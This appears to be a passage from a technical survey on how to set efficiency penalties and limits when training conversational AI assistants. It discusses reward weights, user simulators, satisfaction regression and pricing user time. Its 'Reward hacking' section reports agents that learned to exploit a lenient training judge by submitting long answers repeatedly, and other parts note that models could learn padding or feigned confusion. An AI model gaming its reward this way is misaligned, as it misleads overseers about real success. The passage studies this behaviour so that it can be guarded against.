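The effect of the next update may be quite different from the effect of training to the end. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied language models trained on weighted combinations of objectives and found that some objectives often improved while others got worse, in a pattern that varied strongly from model to model. They derive a rule for small updates: an objective improves when its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, meaning that the two tend to be high together. For a success reward with a fixed penalty on cost, success improves when

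$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,\, S - wC) = \operatorname{Var}(S) - w\operatorname{Cov}(S, C) > 0$$

Suppose an assistant follows A (50% success, 500 tokens) in a third of its conversations and C (80%, 1,500) in another third. In the rest it writes a long reply based on a guess, which takes 2,500 tokens and succeeds 50% of the time. Average success and average length are uncorrelated across these three choices, so $\operatorname{Cov}(S, C)$ is zero. The first updates then raise success and save tokens at *any* positive weight, mainly by making the long guesses less common. Once the guesses are gone, success keeps rising only if the weight is below 0.30. A developer who stopped training early might see little difference between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, although continued training would lead to C at 0.1 and to A at 0.5.

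An early penalty can also remove a skill before the assistant has learned to use it. Suppose an untrained assistant asks C's three questions but uses the replies poorly, so it succeeds only 55% of the time. At a weight of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, asking scores 0.40 and answering at once scores 0.45. Training then discourages the questions, and the assistant gets no more practice at using the replies. At a weight of 0.02, asking scores 0.52 and answering at once scores 0.49, so the assistant keeps asking and can improve to 80% success. If the developer then raises the weight to 0.1, asking scores 0.65, still above 0.45, so the assistant keeps to C, whereas a weight of 0.1 from the start leads to A.

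A developer can check this by training one assistant at the higher weight from the beginning and another at a low weight before switching to the higher one. If both end up behaving the same way, the objective probably explains the behaviour. If the second does better on the same reward, the early penalty was hindering the first assistant's learning.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) makes a similar argument about reasoning models, and concludes that a constant penalty shortens their reasoning before accuracy has levelled off. Its remedy is a schedule in two phases:

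$$\lambda_t = \begin{cases} \gamma, & t < t_0 \\ \alpha\,(t - t_0), & t \ge t_0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is negative, so longer answers earn a bonus until step $t_0$, when accuracy on a separate set of problems stabilises. After that, the penalty starts at zero and grows with every step. Compared with a constant penalty, this schedule often gave similar or higher accuracy with answers of similar or shorter length.

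For an assistant, the bonus in the first phase looks risky because it could teach the model to ask pointless questions, a habit the second phase would then have to undo. A weight of zero would let the model explore without rewarding length for its own sake. The schedule also doesn't remove the need to choose a weight, since the final penalty depends on the slope $\alpha$ and on how long training continues. Running the second phase for 200 steps instead of 100 doubles the final penalty.

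The Leash run with an early penalty, described above, suggests the opposite. That model's answers were already very long, so the penalty could probably remove a lot of unnecessary text before it cut anything useful. A late penalty seems safer when the model still has to learn how to ask, but an early one may do no harm if the model already does the task well and its answers are just too long.

### Reward hacking

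Raising the weight can also remove the incentive to deceive the judge. Suppose an assistant can raise its score from a lenient judge by 0.2 if it pads its reply with 1,000 tokens. At any weight below 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, the padding increases its reward. Just above that weight, the padding reduces its reward, so the assistant drops it and its score from the judge falls. The training results would show a sharp drop in measured success, even though users had lost nothing.

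Yao and colleagues saw agents exploit a judge in this way in Turtle-Gym. Qwen3-8B played the user and scored the answers during training, and GPT-4o did both in testing. Agents learned to submit long answers repeatedly, which caused the training judge to mistakenly reveal parts of the twist or give credit for explanations that didn't contain it.

After the switch to GPT-4o, the UserRL agent kept only 15% of its training reward, while the BAO agent kept 58%. Their test scores were 0.06 and 0.11, which implies training scores of about 0.39 and 0.20. UserRL therefore scored about twice as high as BAO in training but only about half as high in testing.

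BAO's penalties seem to have helped with this. Removing them slightly raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's score in Function-Gym, where fixed rules check the answers and there is no language model to exploit. Removing them lowered its score in Telepathy-Gym and Turtle-Gym, where the simulator changed between training and testing. The results were mixed for a 1.7-billion-parameter agent. Without the penalties, its Telepathy-Gym score fell from 0.61 to 0.44, but its Turtle-Gym score rose from 0.07 to 0.08. The test sets are small, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a penalty on repeated submissions blocks a habit that worked on one particular judge.

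An efficiency penalty can therefore appear to reduce success with the training simulator while improving it with anyone else. A developer who never changes the simulator may then choose a penalty weight from the sweep that is too low.

### Dependence on the simulator

An honest simulator can also lead training to select the wrong policy, because the value of a question depends on how users reply. In the four-policy example, C beats A at any weight below 0.30 per 1,000 tokens. Suppose real users sometimes misread the questions or answer only one of the three, so that C succeeds 65% of the time and takes 2,000 tokens. C then beats A only at weights below 0.10. At a weight of 0.2, training in the simulator would still select C, which scores 0.50 there against 0.40 for A. With real users, C would score only 0.25, while A would still score 0.40.

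The best evidence on how much the simulator matters comes from Suh and colleagues, who trained assistants that differed only in the simulator they practised with, keeping the starting model, judges and scoring instructions the same. Besides the study with real people, they tested the assistants on WildBench, which supplies real conversations up to the last reply and a checklist for judging that reply. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, and how much of the checklist it satisfied.

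| Simulator in training | Wins over untrained | Checklist satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Model told to role-play a user | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real user's first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with a persona, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

With the same reward, the checklist score varied by almost eight points depending on the simulator. Assistants trained with a role-playing simulator won 60.0% of comparisons when it had 14 billion parameters and 63.3% when it had 32 billion, a difference within the margin of error. With fine-tuned simulators of the same sizes, the win rate rose from 68.4% to 75.0%.

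These assistants were rewarded for conversation quality, with no efficiency penalty, so the study doesn't measure how a weight's effect changes between simulators. The invented example suggests that it would change.

The study does offer an easy check, which is to test an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained against. Assistants trained against role-playing models did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired them with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing models it hadn't been trained with. The assistants trained against role-playing models had also failed to improve on the untrained assistant with real people, so their results with a second simulator were a fair indication of how they would do with people.

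Suh and colleagues also reserved another fine-tuned simulator for testing. They built it from chats from a different time and with different assistants, which makes it a stricter test than a new prompt for the same model. A developer comparing weights could do the same and check whether the weight that looks best with the training simulator also looks best with the reserved one.

The main obstacle to a full test is training time. One of BAO's reinforcement-learning runs took about 20 hours on a server with eight graphics processors, so three runs at each of five weights would take about twelve and a half days on the same server. Testing the 15 finished assistants with a second simulator requires no further training.

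## Ways to choose a weight or a limit

Fifteen training runs can show how five weights affect an assistant, but the developer still has to decide which result is best. Many developers skip this step and set the weight by hand, as Wu and colleagues did for CollabLLM. More recently, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) also used a hand-set weight. It scores user effort from 0 to 1, based on the number of turns and the tokens each side writes, and subtracts 0.01 times this score from the reward. The most laborious conversation therefore loses only as much reward as a drop of one percentage point in the success rate. If that conversation takes the user five minutes, the weight implies that a completed task is worth 500 minutes of the user's time. That is unlikely to be how anyone actually weighs the two, but such a small penalty may still be a sensible way to break ties between successful conversations.

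### Searching over weights

A sweep requires a lot of training if every weight needs its own assistant. Ultes and colleagues reduced the training needed by giving the weights to the policy as an input. They drew new weights at random for each training conversation, so a single policy learned to behave at any setting. They trained it on 3,000 simulated conversations in a domain, then tested it at nine settings. Training a separate policy for each setting took 9,000 conversations.

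In all six domains, success rose with the weight on success and then levelled off. Ultes and colleagues picked a weight by hand near the edge of this plateau, where success was close to its highest and conversations were still fairly short. They avoided the very edge in case the curves were slightly wrong. They then trained new policies with the chosen rewards and compared them with policies trained with the conventional reward of 20 points for success. Both rewards subtracted 1 point per turn.

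| Domain | Success | Turns | Chosen success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 44.6% → 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 | 47 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% → 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 | 47 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% → 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 | 30 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% → 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 | 30 |
| Televisions | 75.7% → 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 | 30 |
| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% → 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 | 14 |

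With a success reward of 14, an extra turn must raise the chance of success by 7.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. With a reward of 47, it must raise it by only 2.1. (The paper's text and table disagree about which San Francisco domain got 47 and which got 30.)

Success rose in five domains, but this doesn't show that the new weights match users' preferences any better. In those domains, the new policies also score higher on the old reward, though only barely for San Francisco restaurants. For laptops, the new policy averages 20 × 0.546 − 8.7, or about 2.2, on the old reward, compared with 1.4 for the policy trained on it. The original training therefore missed a policy that scores higher on the old reward. The larger success reward seems to have helped mainly by making a good policy easier to learn.

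For Cambridge restaurants, the search led Ultes and colleagues to set the success reward too low. They had relied on the single policy's success curve, which differed from the curve they got by training a separate policy for each weight. They suggest that a minimum weight on success would have caught the mistake. A developer could also train separate policies at the chosen weight and neighbouring weights before relying on the result.

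The plateau rule also requires a value judgement. With the four invented policies, a developer who considers C's 80% success close enough to the maximum would choose a weight just under 0.30 per 1,000 tokens, while a developer who insists on D's 86% would choose one just under 0.04. Developers can't tell from the curve whether six more completed tasks per hundred are worth another 1,500 tokens per conversation.

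*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a language model with 9 billion parameters. The assistant's prompt includes the penalties for asking a clarifying question and for each word in the final answer. For example, a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has. The assistant can guess whether this means the men's team or the women's, answer for both, or ask. If the two meanings are equally likely and the assistant knows both answers, asking raises its expected accuracy by about 50 points out of 100 compared with guessing. Asking is therefore better than guessing if the penalty for a question is less than 50 points, and answering for both is better than guessing if the penalty for the extra words is less than 50 points.

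To train the assistant, Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations for each question. For each pair of costs, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the question's possible meanings, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging across meanings kept the assistant from learning to imitate lucky guesses. The trained assistant adapted to the costs in its prompt, including values it hadn't seen in training, while models given only the instructions and some examples did not. A developer could therefore try new weights without retraining. But the method doesn't choose the costs, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' preferences or feedback to future work.

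### Fitting weights to users' ratings

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997 that developers infer the weights from what users say about a system. People carry out set tasks and rate their satisfaction. The developer records whether each task succeeded, along with costs such as the number of utterances, and fits a linear regression that predicts satisfaction:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

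Here $\kappa$ measures task success, corrected for chance agreement, and the $c_i$ are the costs. The function $\mathcal{N}$ normalises each quantity by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The regression produces the coefficients $\alpha$ and $w_i$, and the developer can then use the formula to score new conversations without another survey.

Normalisation puts utterances and success on a common scale, so the coefficients show how strongly each one goes with satisfaction. A training reward needs a price per utterance instead, and the developer gets it by undoing the normalisation. If $\sigma_\kappa$ and $\sigma_i$ are the standard deviations of success and of cost $i$, the price of one unit of that cost, in units of success, is

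$$w = \frac{w_i\,\sigma_\kappa}{\alpha\,\sigma_i}$$

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on 16 callers to two train-timetable services. The coefficients are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, which are utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding. The standard deviations are about 0.35 for success and 12.3 for repairs, so one repair counts as much as a drop of 0.055 in the success score. If the standard deviation of repairs were half as large in another group of callers, the same coefficients would make each repair count twice as much.

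The total number of utterances drops out of the equation, even though satisfied callers had much shorter conversations. Its correlation with the number of repairs is 0.91, so a regression on 16 callers can hardly separate their effects. An assistant trained on this formula would not be penalized for a long conversation that contained no repairs.

Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, a paper first published in 2000, used fitted weights to train ELVIS, a system that reads out email over the telephone. From 219 calls by 73 people, the regression gave this reward, with every term normalised:

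$$0.27\,(\text{completion}) + 0.54\,(\text{recognition}) - 0.09\,(\text{interruptions}) + 0.15\,(\text{rejections})$$

Recognition is how accurately the system understood the caller. Interruptions are times when the caller spoke over the system, and rejections are times when the system said it hadn't understood. Together, the four measures explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

The reward includes neither turns nor time, and calls became longer. Six new users of the trained system took 25.8 turns and 369 seconds per call, versus 20.0 turns and 312 seconds for the earlier callers. The new users were also more satisfied (31.7 versus 27.5 out of 40) and completed more tasks. The longer calls may have been worth it, but six people are too few to be confident.

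The positive coefficient on rejections is harder to accept, because it means the system scores higher when it tells callers it hasn't understood them. Callers may have preferred an honest admission to a wrong action. ELVIS had a fixed rule for rejections, so it could do little to exploit this, but a language model trained on the same formula could learn to claim confusion more often.

These oddities arise because a regression compares different people with different problems, while the weight should reflect how one more question affects the *same* user. Suppose callers with simple requests need 4 turns and rate the call 4.5, while callers with complicated requests need 12 turns and rate it 2.5. The fitted line falls by 0.25 points per turn. But complicated requests may be frustrating for other reasons, and an extra question might have improved those calls. The error can also go in the other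 direction if people who enjoy a conversation tend to continue it. Length then gets a positive coefficient, and training encourages padding. Developers can get a better estimate by adding or removing a question at random in otherwise similar conversations and comparing the ratings.

Walker and colleagues warn against applying fitted weights too readily to other systems or tasks. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), predictions for a second system were much better when it gave train times than when it handled voice dialling and messages.

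### Pricing the user's time

Economists often value people's time at their wage, or at what they would pay to shorten a journey, as *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) explains. A developer can use such a figure to convert time spent reading, typing and waiting into money, then divide that amount by the value of a completed task to get a weight.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, priced the waiting. They studied the setting that controls how much a model reasons, and defined the full cost of a task as

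$$C_{\text{full}} = C_{\text{API}} + \frac{v\,N}{3600\,r}$$

where $C_{\text{API}}$ is the provider's bill, $N$ is the number of tokens the model generates, $r$ is its speed in tokens per second, and $v$ is the mean hourly wage in the United States, $33.54. For GPT-5.6-terra on command-line tasks, waiting made up over 80% of the full cost at every setting they compared. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else in the meantime, which is often untrue of long coding tasks.

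In an ordinary conversation, reading and typing probably take more of the user's time than waiting. Suppose the assistant asks a 40-word question that needs a 10-word answer. A user who reads 240 words a minute and types 40 would spend 10 seconds reading and 15 typing. With an assumed 5 seconds to think and 6 to wait for the next message, the question takes 36 seconds, or 34 cents of the user's time at $33.54 an hour.

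Now assume that success saves the user a 15-minute phone call, worth $8.39. The weight is 0.34 / 8.39, or 0.04 per question, so a question must raise the chance of success by at least four percentage points to be worth asking. The wage doesn't affect this weight, because 36 seconds is 4% of 15 minutes. The wage does matter when the task has a fixed dollar value. For a task worth $40, the weight would be about 0.008.

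The value of success should also include what the user would lose if the assistant failed. If the user would have to spend half an hour undoing a wrong booking, in addition to making the phone call, success is worth 45 minutes and the weight falls to 0.013 per question.

The same assumptions also give a weight for tokens. If 1,000 tokens are about 750 words, the user needs just over three minutes to read them. For a task that saves 15 minutes, the weight is 0.21 per 1,000 tokens, or about 0.0002 per token, which lies between CollabLLM's two hand-set weights. If the user reads every token in the four-policy example, C, which asks three questions, is the best choice at this weight. It remains the best choice for any task that saves between about 10 and 78 minutes. For a task that saves half an hour, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction without changing the choice.

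Hidden reasoning needs a much lower weight than visible text. Under these assumptions, each visible token takes the user about 0.19 seconds to read. If the model generates 100 tokens a second, each hidden token adds only 0.01 seconds of waiting. Using the weight for visible text on both would therefore penalize hidden tokens almost 20 times too heavily, ignoring the provider's computing costs.

Recent measurements can replace some of the assumptions. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that in coding sessions the model typically generated for 5.7 seconds at a time, and that the median gap before the user's next message was 1.4 minutes. These gaps made up 92.3% of session time. But the average gap was 46.7 minutes, so the total must include meals, meetings and nights, and a developer who counted all of it as effort would set the weight far too high. To estimate the value of a completed task, a developer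 can use *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which gives an estimated market price for each of its office tasks and the time junior workers needed without a language model. That time is the average of the two fastest valid attempts, so slow workers don't inflate it.

The main weakness of this method is that time is a poor measure of annoyance. Zhang and colleagues had people compare conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, people found the one with wordier questions more tiring only 56.7% of the time, barely better than chance. A language model's judgement of whether the questions were worth asking identified the more tiring conversation 73.6% of the time. A customer may resent three seconds spent confirming their only order more than thirty seconds spent choosing a replacement, but a penalty based on time would be ten times as large for the second question.

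### Training on a single rating

A developer can avoid setting separate weights for success and effort by training on overall user satisfaction, which should reflect both. Some evidence suggests that satisfaction captures something success doesn't. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a telephone guide to activities in New Jersey that was trained to maximise task completion alone. Completion rose from 52% to 64%, but callers didn't find the system significantly easier to use and were no keener to use it again. However, the test group had only 21 people, so the ratings may have been too noisy to show an improvement.

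Ratings from real users are hard to collect, and Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning from Real Users* that they are also inconsistent. It is also hard to tell whether the task succeeded when users bring their own goals, which is a problem for PARADISE too. Su and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict success from the course of the conversation, and used its prediction in the conventional reward. After 500 calls, the resulting system did at least as well as one trained with knowledge of the callers' assigned tasks, with 89.5% of callers saying it had succeeded, compared with 84.9% for the other system. This method replaces only the success term, so the developer still has to choose the weight.

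*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) replaces the whole reward with a prediction of how experts would rate the interaction. The predictor learned from calls to a bus information service and used no information about the caller's task. Systems trained on this reward in five other domains did well on both success and satisfaction. Signs of a bad conversation, such as repeated misunderstandings, may be much the same whatever the user wants.

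In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built the rating into the user simulator. They fine-tuned models on real chat logs to write a private assessment of the assistant's last message, including a score from 1 to 5, before replying. The assistant's reward is its average score over the conversation. A small assistant trained this way met 41.4% of the requirements on WildBench, up from 28.8%. Training with the same simulator but a separate judge gave 41.1% and took more than twice as much computation.

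The simulator learned from scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from the logs, not from users' own ratings. On 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the simulators' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.40, depending on model size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models told to role-play a user. The correlation is still weak enough that an assistant trained on these ratings could score well without satisfying users.

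Averaging scores over turns also leaves the penalty for length unclear. Ten turns that each score 4 earn the same reward as two. An assistant whose two replies score 2 and 4 can raise its average from 3 to 4 by adding two pleasant but unnecessary turns that each score 5. The simulator may give lower scores as the conversation gets longer, but nobody has set how quickly they should fall.

An assistant can also get a high rating when it has failed. Naous and colleagues restrict the simulator's reasoning to things a user could notice, such as a badly formatted answer or an ignored instruction. This is realistic, but it means a fluent wrong answer can score 5. For example, a customer may not discover until days later that a refund went to an old card.

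Developers who train on a rating should therefore still record success, turns and tokens for each conversation, so that they can work out the exchange rate the rating implies. If completing the task raises the rating by 2 points and an extra question lowers it by 0.1, the implied weight is 0.05 per question. They would need to vary the questions at random here too, to avoid the problems of regression across users.

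### Is a limit easier to choose?

A limit is easier to choose when a resource can run out, such as server capacity or the ten minutes before a telephone line disconnects callers. The developer can then set the limit without deciding how much task success a gain in efficiency is worth.

The number of questions rarely has a natural limit of this kind. A developer who allows two questions instead of three is making the same trade-off as one who sets a weight, and Zhang and colleagues' customer-service results can be used to estimate the size of that trade-off. The next table uses their averages over eight models, with task reward on a scale of 0 to 100 and effort measured as in the first section. The effort figures are estimates from rounded results.

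| Change in the limit on questions | Reward lost | Effort saved | Reward lost per unit of effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit → 3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 → 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 → 1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 → 0 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

If users would give up one point of reward to avoid a unit of effort, the developer should set no limit on questions. If they would give up 2.5 points, the best limit is two, and if they would give up 4.5, it is one. A limit of three is hardly ever the best choice in these averages, even though it looks like a compromise.

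A question counts for one to three units, so the time-based estimate of 0.04 per question equals between 1.3 and 4 points per unit. At 1.3 points the developer should set no limit, while at 4 points the limit should be one question, so the estimate alone can't determine which to choose.

Percentages can also make a tight limit look less harmful than it is. With a limit of one question, the assistants kept 86% of their reward, but they would have earned most of that without asking anything. They kept only 49% of the extra reward they had gained by asking questions.

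The best limit depends on the model as well as on users' preferences. With a penalty of three points per unit of effort, Zhang and colleagues found that the three models that gained most from each unit did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. If training makes an assistant better at asking questions, an old limit may become too tight, but a weight that reflects users' preferences doesn't need to change.

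But limits are easier to enforce. When Zhang and colleagues told assistants to ask sparingly, user effort fell by only 16%. It didn't fall at all when they used a rule that weighed an estimate of how informative each question would be against a fixed penalty for asking. A penalty can control an assistant's behaviour only if the assistant can predict what a question will gain. Reinforcement learning gives it a chance to learn this, but a developer who needs a guarantee should still use a limit.

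A developer can use even a rough estimate of the weight to check a limit. In the four-policy example, a limit of 1,000 tokens has a multiplier of 0.30 per 1,000 tokens. If the developer estimates from reading time that the weight should be only 0.21 per 1,000 tokens, the limit is too tight, because the tokens it rules out would add more than enough success to justify the extra reading. Raising the limit to 1,500 tokens would let the assistant follow policy C in every conversation, and C is also the policy that a weight of 0.21 selects.

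## Varying the weight by task and by user

A weight estimated for one user and one task may be wrong for others. However, a single weight already allows the assistant to spend longer on hard tasks, so it doesn't need to be lowered for that purpose. If the weight is 0.04 per question, a question is worth asking only when it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. On a simple restaurant booking, the first question would raise the chance of success from 95% to 97%, so the assistant should ask nothing. On a claim for a lost parcel, successive questions would add 20, 12, 7, 5 and 2 percentage points, so it should ask four.

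The price itself should change only if effort costs the user more or less, or if success is worth more or less:

$$w = \frac{\text{cost to the user of one more question}}{\text{value to the user of success}}$$

In the earlier estimate, a question took 36 seconds and success saved 15 minutes, giving a weight of 0.04. A driver who has to listen to the question and answer aloud might need twice as long, which would raise the weight to 0.08. If the question took 36 seconds but success saved an hour, the weight would be 0.01. The formula doesn't include difficulty, although some hard tasks are also valuable.

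Developers often vary the weight for technical reasons. Ultes and colleagues gave the laptop domain a low turn penalty relative to success because success levelled off late there, and CollabLLM's lower weight for documents mostly offsets a narrower success score. Both adjustments can help training, but neither is evidence that the users value their time differently.

### Limits per task and on average

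A limit fixes the amount of effort, so it matters a great deal what the limit applies to. Take the earlier mix of conversations, half of them 200-token lookups and half of them hard tasks for the four invented policies. If every conversation has its policy's average length, four rules give these results:

| Rule | Policy on hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average tokens overall |
|---|---|---|---|
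| At most 1,000 tokens in each conversation | B | 62% | 600 |
| At most 600 tokens on average | Half A, half C | 65% | 600 |
| At most 1,000 tokens on average | 80% C, 20% D | 81% | 1,000 |
| Weight of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | C | 80% | 850 |

The limit on each conversation gives the hard tasks too few tokens, because they can't use the 800 tokens that the lookups leave unused. An average limit lets the assistant use those tokens where they are useful, and it completes slightly more of the hard tasks even with the same total of 600.

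But the 65% is an average over users who get A and users who get C. If the assignment is random, every user at least has the same chance of getting each. An average limit doesn't require random assignment, though, so training could instead give C to people who write long messages and A to people who write short ones.

The policy can achieve a higher success rate by treating users differently if questions help some users more than others. Suppose C succeeds 80% of the time with forthcoming users and 70% with reticent ones, while A succeeds 50% of the time with both. If hard tasks are limited to an average of 1,000 tokens and A and C are the only options, the best policy uses C for every forthcoming user and A for every reticent one, for an overall success rate of 65%. Treating both groups alike would give 62.5%. The best policy therefore stops asking reticent users questions, because the tokens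 raise success more when spent on forthcoming users.

At a weight of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, both groups would get C. A weight between 0.20 and 0.30 would also give A to the reticent users, but only because the questions would no longer be worth the effort for them. Their service wouldn't depend on who else was using the assistant.

A limit on each user's average over a month would be a compromise. A person's hard requests could use what their easy ones leave unused, though someone whose requests are all hard would still get too little. A developer could also give each group of users its own limit or minimum success rate, with its own multiplier, as Lamb and colleagues did for different sizes of allowance.

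### One model for many weights

If weights differ, a single policy can work for all of them by taking the weight as an input, as in the search by Ultes and colleagues. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) writes such a policy as $\pi(y \mid x, w)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $w$ is the weight.

The best-known early example for reasoning models takes an amount instead of a price. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each maths problem, with targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If $L$ is the stated number and $C$ the number of tokens used, their two rewards are

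$$R_{\text{exact}} = S - \alpha\,|L - C|, \qquad R_{\text{max}} = S \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big[\alpha\,(L - C) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big]$$

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. They set $\alpha$ to 0.0003 for the first reward. It penalises answers that are too short as well as too long, so with a target of 3,600 tokens, a correct answer of 500 tokens loses 0.93 of its reward of 1. Easy problems get as much text as hard ones.

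The second reward has a success gate and treats the number as a maximum. With the same $\alpha$, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens over, while the 500-token answer above keeps its full reward. The model trained this way was as accurate as the same model trained without length control, and about one percentage point more accurate than the exact version. It often used as little as half the tokens of the exact version because it could be brief on easy problems.

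The exact version kept its average length within about 3% of the target on maths, but missed the target by 20–40% on other subjects. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model trained with both rewards in turn, using five possible budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Stating a budget in the model's input achieves little unless training enforces it. In the AppWorld experiments of Lamb and colleagues, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within a generous budget of 36 steps, even though its input included the budget. An agent trained on success alone used about the same number of steps whatever the stated budget. Agents trained with budget penalties used more steps on harder tasks and generally more when the budget was larger, and they also adapted to budgets not used in training.

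Some of them did so by making more tool calls per step, about 1.9 when they were allowed 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they were allowed 32. Similarly, an assistant with a limit on turns would probably learn to put several questions in one message, which isn't obviously less work for the user.

A stated budget also requires the user to guess how hard the task is, whereas with a stated penalty the assistant can judge that itself. The assistant trained by Berant and colleagues, which reads the penalties for questions and words in its prompt, asked for clarification in 54.8% of conversations when questions carried no penalty, 42.7% at a weight of 0.02 per question and 18.3% at 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same information without the training, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 23.6% to 49.6%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but its response to the penalty was weaker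 than the trained assistant's.

These rates overstate how well the weight controls the assistant. Berant and colleagues checked individual requests for which the best action changed when the weight rose from 0 to 0.20. The assistant made the right change in 45% of such cases on general-knowledge questions and 62% on questions about financial documents. It had learned to ask fewer questions when the weight was higher, but it often left out ones it should have asked.

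Another approach merges models after training. One model learns from the first objective alone and another from the second, and the developer averages their parameters in the proportions of the desired weights:

$$\theta(w) = w_1\,\theta^{(1)} + w_2\,\theta^{(2)}$$

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes this method, Rewarded Soups, and a variant called Bone Soups, which trains each model on a lopsided mixture of the objectives. Two models can then cover any number of weights, but nobody has trained the combinations in between. An assistant trained only for efficiency would learn to say almost nothing, so lopsided mixtures are a more sensible starting point. Even then, averaging a model that asks three questions with one that asks none may not produce a model that asks one good question.

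MAESTRO trains a single model with weights in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, MAESTRO shifts towards the weights at which the model's weighted reward is lowest. Sampling mostly balanced weights during training worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but with humour and helpfulness, the model lost most of its range.

MAESTRO covered the trade-offs on these tasks at least as well as merging did, and took 8.95 hours on one GPU, compared with 18.5 for Rewarded Soups. Training a separate model for each of eleven weights took 101.9 hours, or about 9.3 hours per model, so MAESTRO covered the whole range in about the time it takes to train a model for one weight.

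The tests used single replies from a 7-billion-parameter model, with no efficiency objective. The method would also have to change to handle such an objective. In the four-policy example, the best possible score is 0.80 at a weight of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens and 0.35 at 0.30, so a search for low scores would concentrate on high weights even if the assistant already behaved perfectly there. It would make more sense to search for the weights at which the assistant falls furthest short of the best possible score.

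### PPP and twenty kinds of user

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained an agent with simulated users who want different things from a conversation. Their method, PPP (for productivity, proactivity and personalisation), uses a language model to rewrite detailed coding and research requests as vague ones, cutting the average coding request from 194 words to 11. The simulated user knows the detailed version and answers the agent's questions about it.

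Each simulated user has one of 20 stated preferences, of which 12 appear in training and 8 only in testing. One user wants no questions, another wants at least three, some answer questions only at the start, and some answer only multiple-choice questions.

The reward adds up three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preference}}$$

The effort part depends on how hard each question is for the user. A low-effort question is one that the detailed request already answers, and it has no penalty. A medium-effort question asks for something the user doesn't know, and has a penalty of 0.1. A high-effort question would make the user do extra work, such as reading code, and has a penalty of 0.5. The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and another 0.05 if it respects the user's preference.

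The weight of the penalty for ignoring a preference differs between users. The agent loses 0.1 for each long-winded question to a user who wants short ones. It loses 1, as much as the whole task is worth, for asking anything of a user who wants no questions. If a user wants at least three questions, the agent loses 1 for each one it leaves out, so each of the first three it asks reduces the penalty by 1.

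The table shows results for a 36-billion-parameter agent that had to find which functions in a codebase needed changing. A session counts as low-effort only if every question in it was low-effort, and the scores are averages over all 20 preferences.

| Training | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Full PPP | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |
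| Without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Success reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |

Adding the effort and preference rewards barely lowered the task score, but the two rewards conflicted. Without the preference reward, the share of low-effort sessions rose from 75.6% to 87.2%, while the rate at which the agent followed preferences fell from 89.3% to 47.3%. A developer who looked only at success and effort would have chosen this version, which would have ignored the wishes of about half the users it questioned.

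Part of the conflict may come from the scoring. If the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, the session counts as high-effort, since the user has to find and fix the mistake. An agent that obeys a user who wants no questions will often be scored this way. On the research tasks, removing the preference reward hardly changed the share of low-effort sessions (47.4%, compared with 47.7%), so the trade-off isn't universal. The adherence figures also leave out every session in which the agent asked nothing, so the agent gets no credit for respecting a user's wish for no questions.

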